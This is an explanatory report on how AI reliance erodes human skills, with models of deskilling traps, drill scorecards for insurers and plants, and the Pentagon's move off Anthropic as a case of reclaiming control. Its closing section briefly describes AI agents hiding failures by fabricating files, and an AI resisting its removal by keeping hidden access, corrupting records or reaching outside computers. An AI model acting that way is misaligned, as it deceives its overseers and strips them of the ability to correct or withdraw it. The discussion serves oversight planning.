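A temporary advantage can push experts into the trap. In another set of simulations, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. People also made a random choice 2% of the time, so that someone would always try the alternative. Assuming people reconsider their choice once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect, but a boost of 17 weeks or more left every simulated population relying on AI. The cutoff is probably sharp because everyone in the model learns and forgets at the same speed.

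Crowding makes returning easier because it raises the lower threshold by c. With c = 0.3, people would go back once b fell below 0.62. But crowding matters mainly for work that has to be original, such as advertising. An insurer loses nothing if its claims decisions all look alike, so the version without crowding fits insurers better.

### Relearning matters more than forgetting

In Lambiotte's calculations, doubling the relearning speed, g, raised the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, but changing the fading speed, f, had no effect. This makes sense for people who have already lost all their skill, since it no longer matters how quickly they lost it.

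How fast skills fade matters earlier, while some people use AI and others don't. If b is 0.6 and people's skills have had time to adjust, the population goes on to full AI use once 71% of people use AI when skills fade slowly, but once 48% do when skills fade four times as fast. When skills fade faster, a shorter period of low prices is also enough to lock people in.

An organization that tracks only how fast its staff lose skill could therefore badly misjudge how hard it would be to go back. It would also need to measure how long people who have relied on AI for years take to regain their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, measured a loss but not how long doctors would take to recover.

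Lambiotte infers that training people who return to manual work would make going back more likely, but that tools that keep their users mentally engaged would only slow the loss of skill, leaving the threshold unchanged. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, are more hopeful about such tools. Their model is very similar, except that AI users' skill can settle at a floor above zero. Tools that include some practice raise this floor, and a high enough floor removes the trap.

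By the model's approximate formula, with crowding at 0.25 and ρ at 1, AI users would have to keep about 47% of an expert's skill to remove the trap. Without crowding they would have to keep about 97%, so even this more hopeful model gives an insurer little reassurance. The two models give different results for engaging tools because one assumes that someone who uses AI for years with a little practice keeps some skill indefinitely, while the other assumes that person slowly loses all of it. Studies that last a few months can't show which assumption is right.

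### Who holds the skill

Two populations can have the same share of AI users and the same average skill, and still end up in opposite states. Consider 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 use AI and 6,000 are skilled:

| | Skilled people working alone | Skilled AI users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 3,000 of 3,000 | 3,000 of 7,000 | Everyone returns to manual work |
| Population B | 1,200 of 3,000 | 4,800 of 7,000 | Everyone uses AI |

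The outcomes follow from a boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations with b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4. People in the model copy others based on the earnings they can see. In population A, everyone working alone does well and attracts imitators. In population B, most people working alone do badly, and skilled AI users earn no more than unskilled ones. The AI users' skill makes a difference only if they return to working alone before it fades. Near the boundary, the skill of someone working alone has about three times as much influence as the same skill in an AI user.

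Average skill is thus a mediocre predictor of where a population will end up. In one set of simulations that started with 70% AI users, it predicted the outcome correctly 86% of the time. A calculation that tracked each group's average skill, and how much skill varied among the people working alone, was correct 97% of the time.

This result concerns people who drift towards or away from AI by choice. If an organization switched its AI off tomorrow, both populations would have the same 6,000 skilled people available, regardless of who had been using AI.

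Frigerio and colleagues also found that average skill can be misleading, because when people rarely change how they work, they split into a group that stays expert and a group that can hardly do the job. The gap between the two groups' average skills is ρ/(1 + ρ) of the range from the floor to an expert's skill, or 29% when ρ is 0.4 and 75% when it is 3. An average of 0.6 could therefore describe a workforce of fairly competent people or one in which a minority can't do the work at all.

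The split also weakens the trap, because people who keep working alone stay good at it and remain worth copying. When Frigerio and colleagues assumed that everyone working alone had the population's average skill, a population could get stuck in either state for any AI benefit between 0.33 and 0.92. When they tracked each person's skill, with ρ near 1, the range shrank to 0.79–0.96.

### How capable AI can get before skill collapses

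Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, look for the level of AI capability at which human skill collapses. Using the same letters as before, and d for the share of work that people delegate to AI, their equation for skill is

rate of change of s = g × (s + ε) × (1 − s) × (1 − d) − f × s × d

The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The AI's capability, K, is 1 when the AI is as good as a human expert. People delegate more when K exceeds their own skill and when others around them delegate.

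In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about K = 0.85, where the drop is steepest. They call this an enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which more food for the prey destabilizes the system.

The threshold depends partly on how the model is set up. Without random variation, the equations allow fully skilled people who don't delegate to stay that way until K reaches 1. The earlier collapse happens because chance leads some people to delegate, and others follow. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8 and have a reason to delegate more once K exceeds their skill, so a threshold just above 0.8 may partly reflect that starting value. Park and colleagues varied five other settings, which moved the threshold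 between about 0.82 and 0.92, but their published tests of the threshold don't vary the starting skill.

Park and colleagues compare real AI with the threshold by dividing its scores on medical, legal, coding and general knowledge tests by those of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. But passing a bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer, and the researchers say these figures should be read as upper limits.

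They set how fast skills fade using one figure from each of four fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study. One figure is enough to set the speed but not to show that the equation is right. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all of the pilots would once have passed. Their equation also fits mathematics scores from 15 countries well, but that fit uses internet access as a proxy for delegation to AI. None of this tests for a sudden collapse, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

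Park and colleagues' equation doesn't support their warning that a society that had delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. The paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. With the paper's baseline speeds and no AI, the equation takes people from no skill to half of full skill in about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in about the same time. People stay trapped in this model mainly because they keep delegating.

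At the same learning speed, people in Lambiotte's model would get back to half of full skill in only 14 steps. Complete beginners learn fastest in his equation and slowest in Park's. How fast they really learn probably depends on whether anyone is left to teach them. The accountants at AccComp took about two years, even with plenty of help.

### Reserving tasks for people

Park and colleagues report that AI failures can be good for human skill, because people have to do the work themselves until the AI works again. They also simulated a rule that reserves a share of tasks for people. The table shows average skill at the end of simulations with K set to 0.9.

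| Share of time or tasks without AI | AI failures | Reserved tasks, plus 5% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 10% | not given | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.35 | not given |
| 30% | not given | 0.42 |
| 40% | not given | 0.53 |

Reserving 20% of tasks for people, or about one day a week, nearly doubles the skill they end up with, but only to 0.31, well under half of their starting skill of 0.8. The paper's claim that this rule preserves most of human capability is therefore wrong on its own figures. Reserving 40% of tasks was the only option tested that kept skill above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

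Failures help in this model because, like reserved tasks, they force people to practice. The simulation doesn't count the harm that failures cause. Real failures may also give people less practice than simulated ones, because staff can wait for the AI to come back, as some investors seem to have done during ChatGPT outages. An organization would do better to schedule practice than to rely on AI failures to provide it.

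Which tasks people keep also matters. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who meets tasks that teach something, routine tasks, and novel tasks that AI can't do. An unskilled worker earns 15 points by giving AI a task that teaches something and 10 by doing it alone, but doing it alone brings a 30% chance of becoming skilled, compared with 5% for a routine task. A skilled worker earns 100 points by doing a novel task and 1 by leaving it to AI.

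For someone who plans ahead, the best policy in this example is to do the tasks that build skill alone and give AI the routine ones. If one task in ten is novel, being skilled adds about 10 points per task on average, so a 30% chance of becoming skilled soon makes up for the 5 points lost by working alone. Yang and colleagues made these numbers up as an illustration, but the example suggests that a rule reserving 20% of tasks for people working without AI could achieve very little if managers filled the quota with the easiest work.

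### If managers decide

Managers usually decide whether an organization's staff use AI. This could remove Lambiotte's trap, which exists because people go back to working without AI one at a time and give up before they have recovered.

In his fully dependent population with b = 0.6, suppose a manager orders everyone to stop using AI at once. If skills take about five weeks to adapt, then after 4.6 weeks staff earn more than they did with AI. Until then, they lose output equal to about 1.2 weeks of expert work. If skills take a year to adapt, staff take 11 months to reach that point and lose about 12 weeks of expert work. Many employers could absorb either loss.

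But output on the first day would be zero. A company could perhaps tolerate that in market research, but a hospital could not tolerate it in intensive care. In a critical process, managers would have to move staff back to working without AI in small groups, while AI did the rest of the work, and keep those groups from giving up early.

Managers may also choose not to go back. In a model by Caosun and Aral (2026), a manager chooses how much AI a worker uses to maximize output over time, and the worker's skill depends on practice. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) write in *Managing the Human Fallback* that, in this model, even a manager who plans ahead can rationally choose long-run skill loss. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on the same equations, uses a discount rate of 0.33 a year for managers and 0.10 for workers. At those rates, output three years away is worth 37% of today's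 output to the manager and 74% to the worker, so the manager has much less reason than the worker to protect the worker's skill.

Singh and colleagues' own model describes an employer whose AI sometimes fails and whose staff can leave. If staff can't leave, the employer gives the most practice to the least skilled, since they have the most to learn and are cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. If staff can leave, offering practice also helps attract people who want to build their skills, and the employer may give more of it to the most skilled instead. The employer may also let a rival do the training and hire from the same pool of workers.

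Lambiotte's model has no hiring, although its random choices can loosely represent newcomers. This probably makes a return look harder than it is for one company in a healthy labor market, because skilled recruits would start well above zero and give others someone worth copying. Leaving out hiring is more reasonable for a whole industry that has adopted AI. In Park and colleagues' simulations of AI failures, newcomers start with the average skill at the time, so replacements get worse as everyone else does. Fixing their starting skill at 0.5 slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

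The trap also shrinks if AI users' own skill improves their results. In one version of Lambiotte's model, the range of b in which people could get stuck narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05 when each point of skill added 0.4 points to AI-assisted work instead of nothing. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with AI and found that preventing skill loss didn't by itself make the pair better than the AI or the person alone. It helped only when they also let the person's skill improve the joint result. An employer might therefore weaken the trap by redesigning work so that skilled people get visibly better results from the AI than unskilled people do.

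None of these models gives a threshold that an organization could use today. Lambiotte didn't calibrate his model against data. Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating ρ as 0.69 × (how long people's choices about AI persist) ÷ (the time it takes to lose half of an unpracticed skill), citing research that puts this half-life at weeks to months for cognitive skills. If choices persist for 12 weeks and the half-life is six weeks, ρ is about 1.4 and the simple formula gives a return threshold of 0.58. If the half-life is instead six months, the threshold is 0.24. Both figures assume that people relearn as fast as they forget, but the speed of relearning is the quantity that matters most here and the one researchers have studied least.

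## How to combine the measurements and follow them over time

An organization that has tested its staff, mapped its AI systems and tried out its written procedures has many separate results. Its principals need to know whether people could take over now and whether that is becoming less likely. How the organization combines the results matters because a single overall score could hide the worst problem. It also matters how often the organization repeats the tests, since the principals need to compare results over time to see a change.

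### The 72-hour proposal

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that an institution should have to show it can run under stress for 72 hours without AI. The post calls a fallback real if staff have drilled it and fake if it exists only in slide decks and risk registers. It develops the idea for chemical plants, where AI mostly advises the operators. AI has also controlled single units by itself, for 35 days in one field test by the companies Yokogawa and JSR.

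The plan for a plant has five parts:

- **Triggers.** Operators switch the AI off, or let it only give advice, if its data is corrupt, its actions make the plant unstable, or the plant nears a safety limit. They also do so if they suspect something is wrong but can't yet prove it.
- **Authority.** Operators at the controls can declare an AI emergency without asking a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff investigate, but they can't veto urgent safety decisions.
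- **Time to safe manual control.** The plant sets a target, such as having the unit stable without AI within 30 minutes, and tests whether people can meet it.
- **Remaining tools.** Staff keep their control screens, hardwired alarms, drawings and written procedures. They lose the AI's suggested settings, its sorting of alarms, its maintenance forecasts and its work instructions.
- **Staged return.** The plant finds the cause of the problem and checks the data and models. The AI then comes back as an adviser only, while people run the unit and compare its advice with their own decisions.

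The post suggests measuring how long it takes to reach safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in drills without AI. It also suggests tracking how often people overrule the AI and how often they practice working manually.

The trigger based on suspicion is probably the most important one. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that use AI agents, gives numerical examples of triggers, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete outage for five minutes. Such rules save time when an agent has plainly failed, but an agent that wrongly approves 5% of claims would never set them off.

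The post illustrates its plan with a hypothetical exercise at a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. An AI has helped run the column for three years when it starts recommending more aggressive settings, and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilize the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer. One junior operator has never run it without the AI. The example shows what a drill might find, but it is not evidence about real plants.

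The post also gives no reason for using 72 hours. Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia began running its computers again 36 hours after a ransomware attack. But The Joint Commission's *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023), an alert from a body that accredits American hospitals, describes that case and still advises hospitals to prepare for four weeks or longer without life-critical technology. A chemical plant can often shut down safely within seconds, so failing a 72-hour test there might mean only lost production. An organization should therefore choose the duration separately for each process.

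### A scorecard for each critical process

The table shows a possible scorecard with six measures, filled in for an imaginary insurer's claims department when it adopts AI and again two years later.

| Measure | Meaning | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time margin | Time before serious harm ÷ time people need to take over | 48 ÷ 12 hours = 4 | 48 ÷ 40 hours = 1.2 |
| Output coverage | Share of the minimum output that people could sustain | 1.33 | 0.35 |
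| Error rate | Share of decisions without AI that are wrong | 3% | 6% |
| Endurance | How long people could carry on before serious harm | More than 4 weeks | 5 days |
| Age of last successful drill | Time since staff last met every target without AI | 2 months | 26 months |
| Rebuild time | Time needed to hire and train until coverage reaches 1 | None needed | 9 months |

This scorecard is a suggestion, not an established standard. The time margin follows the NRC's method for judging manual actions at nuclear plants, and the error rate comes from the forum post. The coverage formula below, the comparison of endurance with rebuild time, and the combination of all six measurements are new, and no organization has tested them.

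The error rate belongs next to coverage because staff can raise their output by checking less. Work can also look complete and still be dangerous. The Joint Commission describes a patient who received the blood thinner warfarin while a hospital's electronic records were down. The computer would normally have warned that another drug the patient was taking strengthened warfarin's effect. Without that warning, and with laboratory results arriving late, the patient developed internal bleeding. A count of patients treated would have included this case as a success.

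### Output coverage

For a single process,

output coverage = qualified staff × unaided output per person ÷ minimum demand

Qualified staff are people who have recently passed a test of doing the job without AI. Minimum demand is the output the organization needs to avoid serious harm, which may be much less than it produces with AI. The organization should set that minimum before a drill, because managers could otherwise lower it to match what staff achieved.

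The insurer must settle 600 urgent claims a day. At first it has 80 qualified adjusters who can each settle 10 a day without AI, or 800 in total, so coverage is 800 ÷ 600, or 1.33. Two years later, 30 adjusters remain and each can settle only 7 a day, or 210 in total. Coverage is now 0.35, and 390 urgent claims would go unsettled each day without AI. At that pace, the insurer would need 86 adjusters, 56 more than it has.

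The formula also shows how much each cause contributed to the fall. If 50 adjusters had left and the rest had kept their old pace, coverage would have dropped to 0.50. If nobody had left but everyone had slowed to 7 claims, it would have dropped only to 0.93. Refresher training for the remaining 30 could therefore raise coverage to 0.50 at best, and the insurer would still have to find 30 more people to reach full coverage.

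Suppose delays become seriously harmful once 2,000 urgent claims are waiting. The insurer's backlog grows by 390 a day, so it would reach that level after about five days. The insurer could therefore pass a 72-hour test with 1,170 claims waiting, and delays could become seriously harmful about two days later.

Endurance is most useful when compared with rebuild time. If the current staff can run the organization without the AI for longer than it takes to hire and train more people, the organization can withdraw the AI without knowing when or whether it will be restored. This insurer's staff can manage for five days, but hiring and training more people would take nine months.

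The formula assumes that twice as many people do twice as much work. That may be wrong if they all need the same supervisor to approve large payments, or if they can't get through on the phone. Only a drill with the whole team would show whether 30 people who can each settle 7 claims can settle 210 together.

### Why averages mislead

Say the insurer has two other critical processes. Registering new claims has a coverage of 1.6, and paying settled claims has 1.5. With settlement at 0.35, the average is 1.15, which looks safe even though about two-thirds of the customers who urgently need money don't get it, because staff can pay only settled claims. Spare people in the payments team would help only if they could settle claims too.

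Principals should therefore look first at the critical process with the lowest coverage. The same goes for the other measures, since a quick takeover doesn't make up for having too few people to do the work afterwards.

An average can also hide differences between people. If 30 adjusters settle an average of 7 claims a day, they might all work at about that pace, or 20 veterans might still settle 10 a day each while 10 newcomers settle 1 each. A refresher course might help a team that has slowed evenly, but not these newcomers. If the 20 veterans retired, the newcomers could settle a total of 10 claims a day, a coverage of about 0.02.

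The insurer should therefore record each person's pace. It should also record how many people can handle the hardest claims, because AWS warns that a fallback plan can fail if only one or two people know how to carry it out.

### Designing a drill

People who know exactly when a drill will happen can prepare for it. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how this could distort the results of emergency drills at nuclear plants. No rule requires plants to rotate the people in these drills, so a plant could coach the same team through several "dress rehearsals" and count only the final performance. The NRC therefore tracks how many of the key emergency staff take part as well as how well they do.

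An insurer could announce that a drill will take place in March, keep the day secret and choose the participants at random. The content should also be a surprise. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation*, Di Santi and Florida test simulated workers on familiar tasks with unexpected complications and on an unfamiliar mix of tasks, because lost skill may not show in routine work. Their simulation can't show how much such tests would reveal about real staff, but the tests are easy to add.

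The cause of the withdrawal should vary too. Galletti and Goldman note in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* that a bank may suspend an AI system that still works because it doubts the results. In that case, staff have to decide whether to stop the system and which of its past decisions to check, neither of which they would practice in a simple outage. The example scenarios in *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), from the island's financial regulator, JFSC, include both an outage at an AI supplier and a fraud detection model that drifts.

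A two-hour drill measures how quickly people take over. A full day gives a first estimate of their pace, and three days also test how well they hand work to the next shift and cope with a backlog. AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Alert Issue 32 Cybersecurity*, a warning to hospitals, advises naming backups for the people who lead the response so that they can rest, since an outage can last weeks. Few organizations could run a four-week drill. But an insurer could have six adjusters work without AI for four weeks while the AI handled the remaining claims. That would show whether individuals keep up their pace, though it wouldn't test the company as a whole.

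Tests should use a real workload where possible. Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks could run their fallback procedures at scale with the staff and skills they have today, and a handful of practice cases can't show this. AWS recommends running full drills outside the live system, which protects customers but may leave out the interruptions and awkward cases of an ordinary day.

The insurer could reduce the risk of using real claims by running the AI in the background. Adjusters would decide each claim without seeing the AI's answer, and a senior adjuster would review any disagreement before the company paid. The AI's answer shouldn't count as correct by default. At a hospital, a clinician outside the drill could watch the AI's warnings and step in if a patient were in danger.

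Every drill also needs a stopping point. If the insurer agrees to turn the AI back on once 1,000 urgent claims are waiting, the backlog would reach that limit on the third day with its 30 adjusters working. The insurer should count this as a failed drill, even though stopping was the right decision.

Someone from outside the department should do the scoring. In an inspection procedure, the NRC (2026) tells inspectors to learn the criteria for a good response before they watch an emergency exercise, and to learn how the plant critiques its own performance. At an insurer, an outside scorer could list the mistakes made in a drill and compare that list with the department's own. If the department missed most of them, its reports on other drills probably aren't reliable either. Managers may also have reasons to make drills easy, and an outside scorer can only partly prevent that.

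### What a perfect record proves

Suppose an organization runs 20 drills and passes them all. The drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. For n drills without a failure, it is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

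at 95% confidence. With n = 20 this gives 13.9%. If drills really failed 14% of the time, an organization would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

| Drills, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Time needed with one drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 15 years |

The formula assumes that the drills are independent and that the failure rate stays the same, but over five years the rate will change because people leave and the AI takes on more work. Organizations therefore can't solve the problem just by waiting for more results.

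Nuclear plants have the same difficulty with the diesel generators that supply emergency power. NUMARC (1989), an industry group, judged that results from fewer than 20 attempts to start or run a generator were too uncertain to act on, while more than 100 could include results over four years old that no longer reflected the generator's condition. It recommended looking at the last 20, 50 and 100 attempts together. For generators that should work 95% of the time, the warning levels were three failures in 20, five in 50 and eight in 100.

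Three failures in 20 attempts can be bad luck, because even equipment that works 95% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of failing at least that often. NUMARC used computer simulations to balance false alarms against missed problems, and recommended a stronger response when more of the warning levels were exceeded.

An organization can also learn more from each drill by scoring the individual decisions people make in it. NRC staff estimated that a nuclear plant's emergency drills would provide about 60 scored decisions a year, such as classifying an emergency or notifying the authorities. They had planned three indicators but combined them because 60 decisions were too few to divide. In the insurer's case, a one-day drill with 30 adjusters provides about 210 decisions. If 6% are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. But the drill is only one trial of whether the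 whole team can cope, and one bad instruction from a supervisor could cause many of the errors.

### Early and late signs

By the time an organization fails a drill, it has already lost the capacity to run without AI. Earlier signs are that people spend fewer hours working without it, those who used to do the job leave, and some written procedures have gone untried for years.

Suppose the insurer's qualified adjusters fall steadily from 80 to 30 over the two years, and the claims each can handle fall steadily from 10 a day to 7. Coverage drops below 1 after about seven months. A yearly drill would reveal this only at the end of the first year, when coverage is already 0.78. But after three months the personnel department could see that only about 74 qualified adjusters remain, which would put coverage at 1.23 even if they had all kept their old pace.

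The pace of change is harder to measure over short periods. Di Santi and Florida propose calculating it as the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests. For the insurer, that is a loss of 1.5 claims a day per person each year, or just under 0.4 a quarter. If a person's result typically varies by two claims from one test day to another, chance can easily shift the average difference between two tests of 30 people by half a claim. A quarterly comparison would therefore often miss the decline, while a yearly one would usually show it.

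Early signs are easier to misread than failed drills, so they should lead to a test. If staff overrule the AI less often, for example, they may have stopped thinking about its decisions, or the AI may have improved.

Untested procedures are the easiest early sign to check for. AWS warns that companies often keep emergency instructions on a system that depends on the same infrastructure as the failed agents, so nobody can read them in an outage. A manager could test this in an afternoon by trying to open the instructions with the AI off.

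### Intervals and alarm levels

An organization could start with the levels below and adjust them as it gets results of its own.

| Sign | Check | Investigate when | Act when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI, per person | Monthly | Less than one day in the past month | None for three months |
| Output coverage, updated for departures | Quarterly | Below 1.25 | Below 1 |
| Time since staff last tested a critical procedure | Quarterly | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
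| Share of qualified staff in a drill in the past year | Quarterly | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Time margin | In each drill | Below 2 | Below 1 |
| Error rate | In each drill | Above the rate before AI | High enough to cause serious harm |
| Full drill | Twice a year | One failure | Two failures in the last four |
| Endurance | Yearly | Shorter than the rebuild time | Shorter than a plausible outage |

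Acting means hiring or retraining people, or restoring a manual way of doing the work, and not giving AI any more of that process until the result improves.

Some of these levels have better support than others. A coverage of 1.25 leaves just enough people if a fifth are absent. The three-month limit on practice is based on the 1971 experiment in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated after four months without flying, though office skills may fade faster or slower. One day a month is a guess at how much practice people need, and it would take up about 5% of their working time. When a reader of the forum post asked for a cost-benefit analysis of such drills, the post's author replied that the answer probably varies a lot by sector.

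The participation levels come from the NRC, which accepted 80% as generous because it had no historical data. The 12-month limit on procedures follows NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft from another nuclear industry group. The draft would require a plant to attempt each emergency objective at least twice in two years, and two failures would raise an alarm. But a plant that made only two attempts, with a 50% chance of failing each one, would avoid the alarm 75% of the time.

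Four drills in two years work better. An organization with the same 50% chance of failing each drill would fail at least two of them 69% of the time. One with only a 10% chance of failing each drill would get a false alarm about 5% of the time. AWS also recommends two full drills a year, plus a discussion of the procedures every quarter. The Joint Commission suggests drills once a year or once a quarter, depending partly on how many staff have left and how much experience the rest have working without their systems.

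An insurer shouldn't copy the NRC's pass mark for emergency drills without checking it. The NRC gives a plant extra attention if it makes fewer than 90% of the scored decisions correctly. It inferred from old inspection reports that plants normally got 96% right, then allowed for a variation of 9.7 percentage points using a calculation it admitted wasn't rigorous. The usual formula for 120 independent decisions, roughly two years' worth, gives 1.7 points. Mistakes tend to cluster in one drill, so the real variation is probably larger, but a plant might still get considerably worse before it fell below 90%. An insurer should set its own level from the results it got before adopting AI.

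An alarm is a reason to investigate, as in the nuclear crew tests, and the NRC treats its emergency indicators the same way. False alarms will be common. If an organization watches six measures for each of three processes, and each of the 18 measures has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one about 60% of the time.

Indicators like these may also be better at finding extreme cases than small differences. When the NRC compared its first set of indicators with its earlier judgments of 17 reactors, the indicators generally separated the poor performers from the best but were less useful for those in the middle. A claims department with a coverage of 0.35 should be easy to spot, but it may take several more drills to confirm that a department's coverage has slipped from 1.3 to 1.2.

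The next drill should come sooner after a failure. The NRC's *Item B-56 Diesel Reliability* describes an interim program under which plants would test generators at least monthly, and more often if a generator had failed twice in its last 20 attempts. An insurer that failed a drill could fix the problem and repeat the drill within a month. As in the nuclear crew tests, the repeat drill should use new cases and the first failure should still count.

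## Whether manual capacity shows that control could be reclaimed

An insurer with 80 practiced adjusters could still fail to get rid of its AI if its board didn't know anything was wrong or had no legal right to end the contract. Another insurer, with no adjusters, might replace a faulty AI with a different one in a week. Manual capacity is therefore not enough to reclaim control, and not always necessary for it. It can still be a useful warning sign if such exceptions are rare, or if principals can tell when one applies to them.

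### Capable staff who still can't take over

Capable staff can take over only if someone has the authority to withdraw the AI. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People have the authority to withdraw the system | People lack the authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can do the work** | Ukraine's power companies took their control systems offline in 2015 and sent crews to close the breakers. | Operators at a plant Bainbridge knew of could run it manually, but did so at night when management was absent. |
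| **Staff can't do the work** | AccComp's managers withdrew its tax software, and the accountants missed a step for two years. | An imaginary claims office has no adjusters left, and only its parent company can switch off the AI. |

A drill can distinguish the top row from the bottom one. But it normally begins after someone has decided to switch the AI off, so it assumes that someone has the authority to do so. An organization could instead start the drill with a report of a suspected fault and time how long staff take to find someone who can order the AI switched off.

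Authority can also stay in dispute for months. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a judge in California ruled for the company in August on broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation.

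People may also be unwilling to give up an AI they like. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some military users were stalling on the order to stop using Claude, while others were preparing to return to it because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said the department's IT staff hated the order because they had only just got operators comfortable with AI. These are anonymous accounts from a few people, so they don't show how common the reluctance was. But the order mostly meant swapping one AI for another, and an order to work without any AI would probably meet more resistance.

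Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects similar conflicts across whole societies. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc that defends it. Those who lose out could organize against it, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers, and argues that a drift towards AI control might reverse. That is a fair objection to any claim that the drift is irreversible. But a movement that won a vote to withdraw AI from hospitals would still need people who could run the hospitals without it.

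Principals may not realize they should withdraw the AI, particularly if they learn about its work mainly from its own reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents hid failures, sometimes by fabricating files. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the current law is.

Staff who can do the work unaided are also well placed to notice such problems, but a better AI can reduce an organization's reason to maintain that ability. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that uses an automated checker and its own staff to look for errors. In their illustration, the organization with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organization has stopped paying for routine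 practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it, since a good checker makes human skill less useful day to day. Gan and Gan chose the settings behind these numbers, and the gap after a failure shrinks to six points within ten periods because the organization starts rebuilding at once.

An AI system that works against its own removal is the hardest case. It might keep access that nobody knows about, or corrupt the records that staff need. If it has reached computers outside the organization, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, adjusters could settle every claim by hand and the AI could still be out of control. Manual capacity would still remove one source of its leverage, because it could no longer make its removal unbearable by stopping the work. The principals could also cut off its power and network access as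 soon as they became suspicious, without waiting for proof.

Suppose a board estimates a 90% chance that its staff could do the work without AI, a 90% chance that it would have the authority to withdraw the AI, a 60% chance that it would learn about a fault in time, a 70% chance that people would go through with the withdrawal, and a 95% chance that the AI would actually stop. If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of reclaiming control is their product, about 32%. Making it certain that staff could do the work would add only about four percentage points, while raising the chance of learning about the fault in time to 90% would add about 16. But if the chance that staff could do the work fell to 10%, the chance of reclaiming control would fall below 4%. High manual capacity is therefore fairly weak evidence that control could be reclaimed, but very low capacity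 almost rules it out unless there is another way to get the work done.

### Leaving without going manual

The Pentagon mostly switched from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the work had moved by September 10, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. Michael also said that all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for organizing intelligence, had moved months earlier. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, contradicts his claim about Maven. Its unnamed sources said Claude was part of Maven and that the department was still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran.

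On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People took over some tasks, and one official told Military Times that staff were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. But most of the work apparently moved to another AI system, so an organization can stop using one AI system without being able to do all its work manually.

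The Pentagon might not be able to leave Anthropic quickly, though. Seven months would have been far too long if it had discovered a dangerous fault. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven also used prompts and workflows that its maker, Palantir, had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Leaving may be much easier for companies with less integrated systems. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*, a manager at FTI Technology says his firm would switch to an OpenAI model for any client worried by the dispute.

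A replacement AI restores control only if it lacks the problem that made the principals want to leave:

| Reason for leaving | Would another AI help? |
|---|---|
| The supplier goes bankrupt or raises its price | Yes, if the replacement is ready in time |
| The supplier forbids an important use | Only if a rival allows it |
| The model makes a particular kind of mistake | Only if the new model doesn't make it too |
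| The data, instructions or connections are faulty | Not until someone repairs them |
| The principals distrust advanced AI in general | No |

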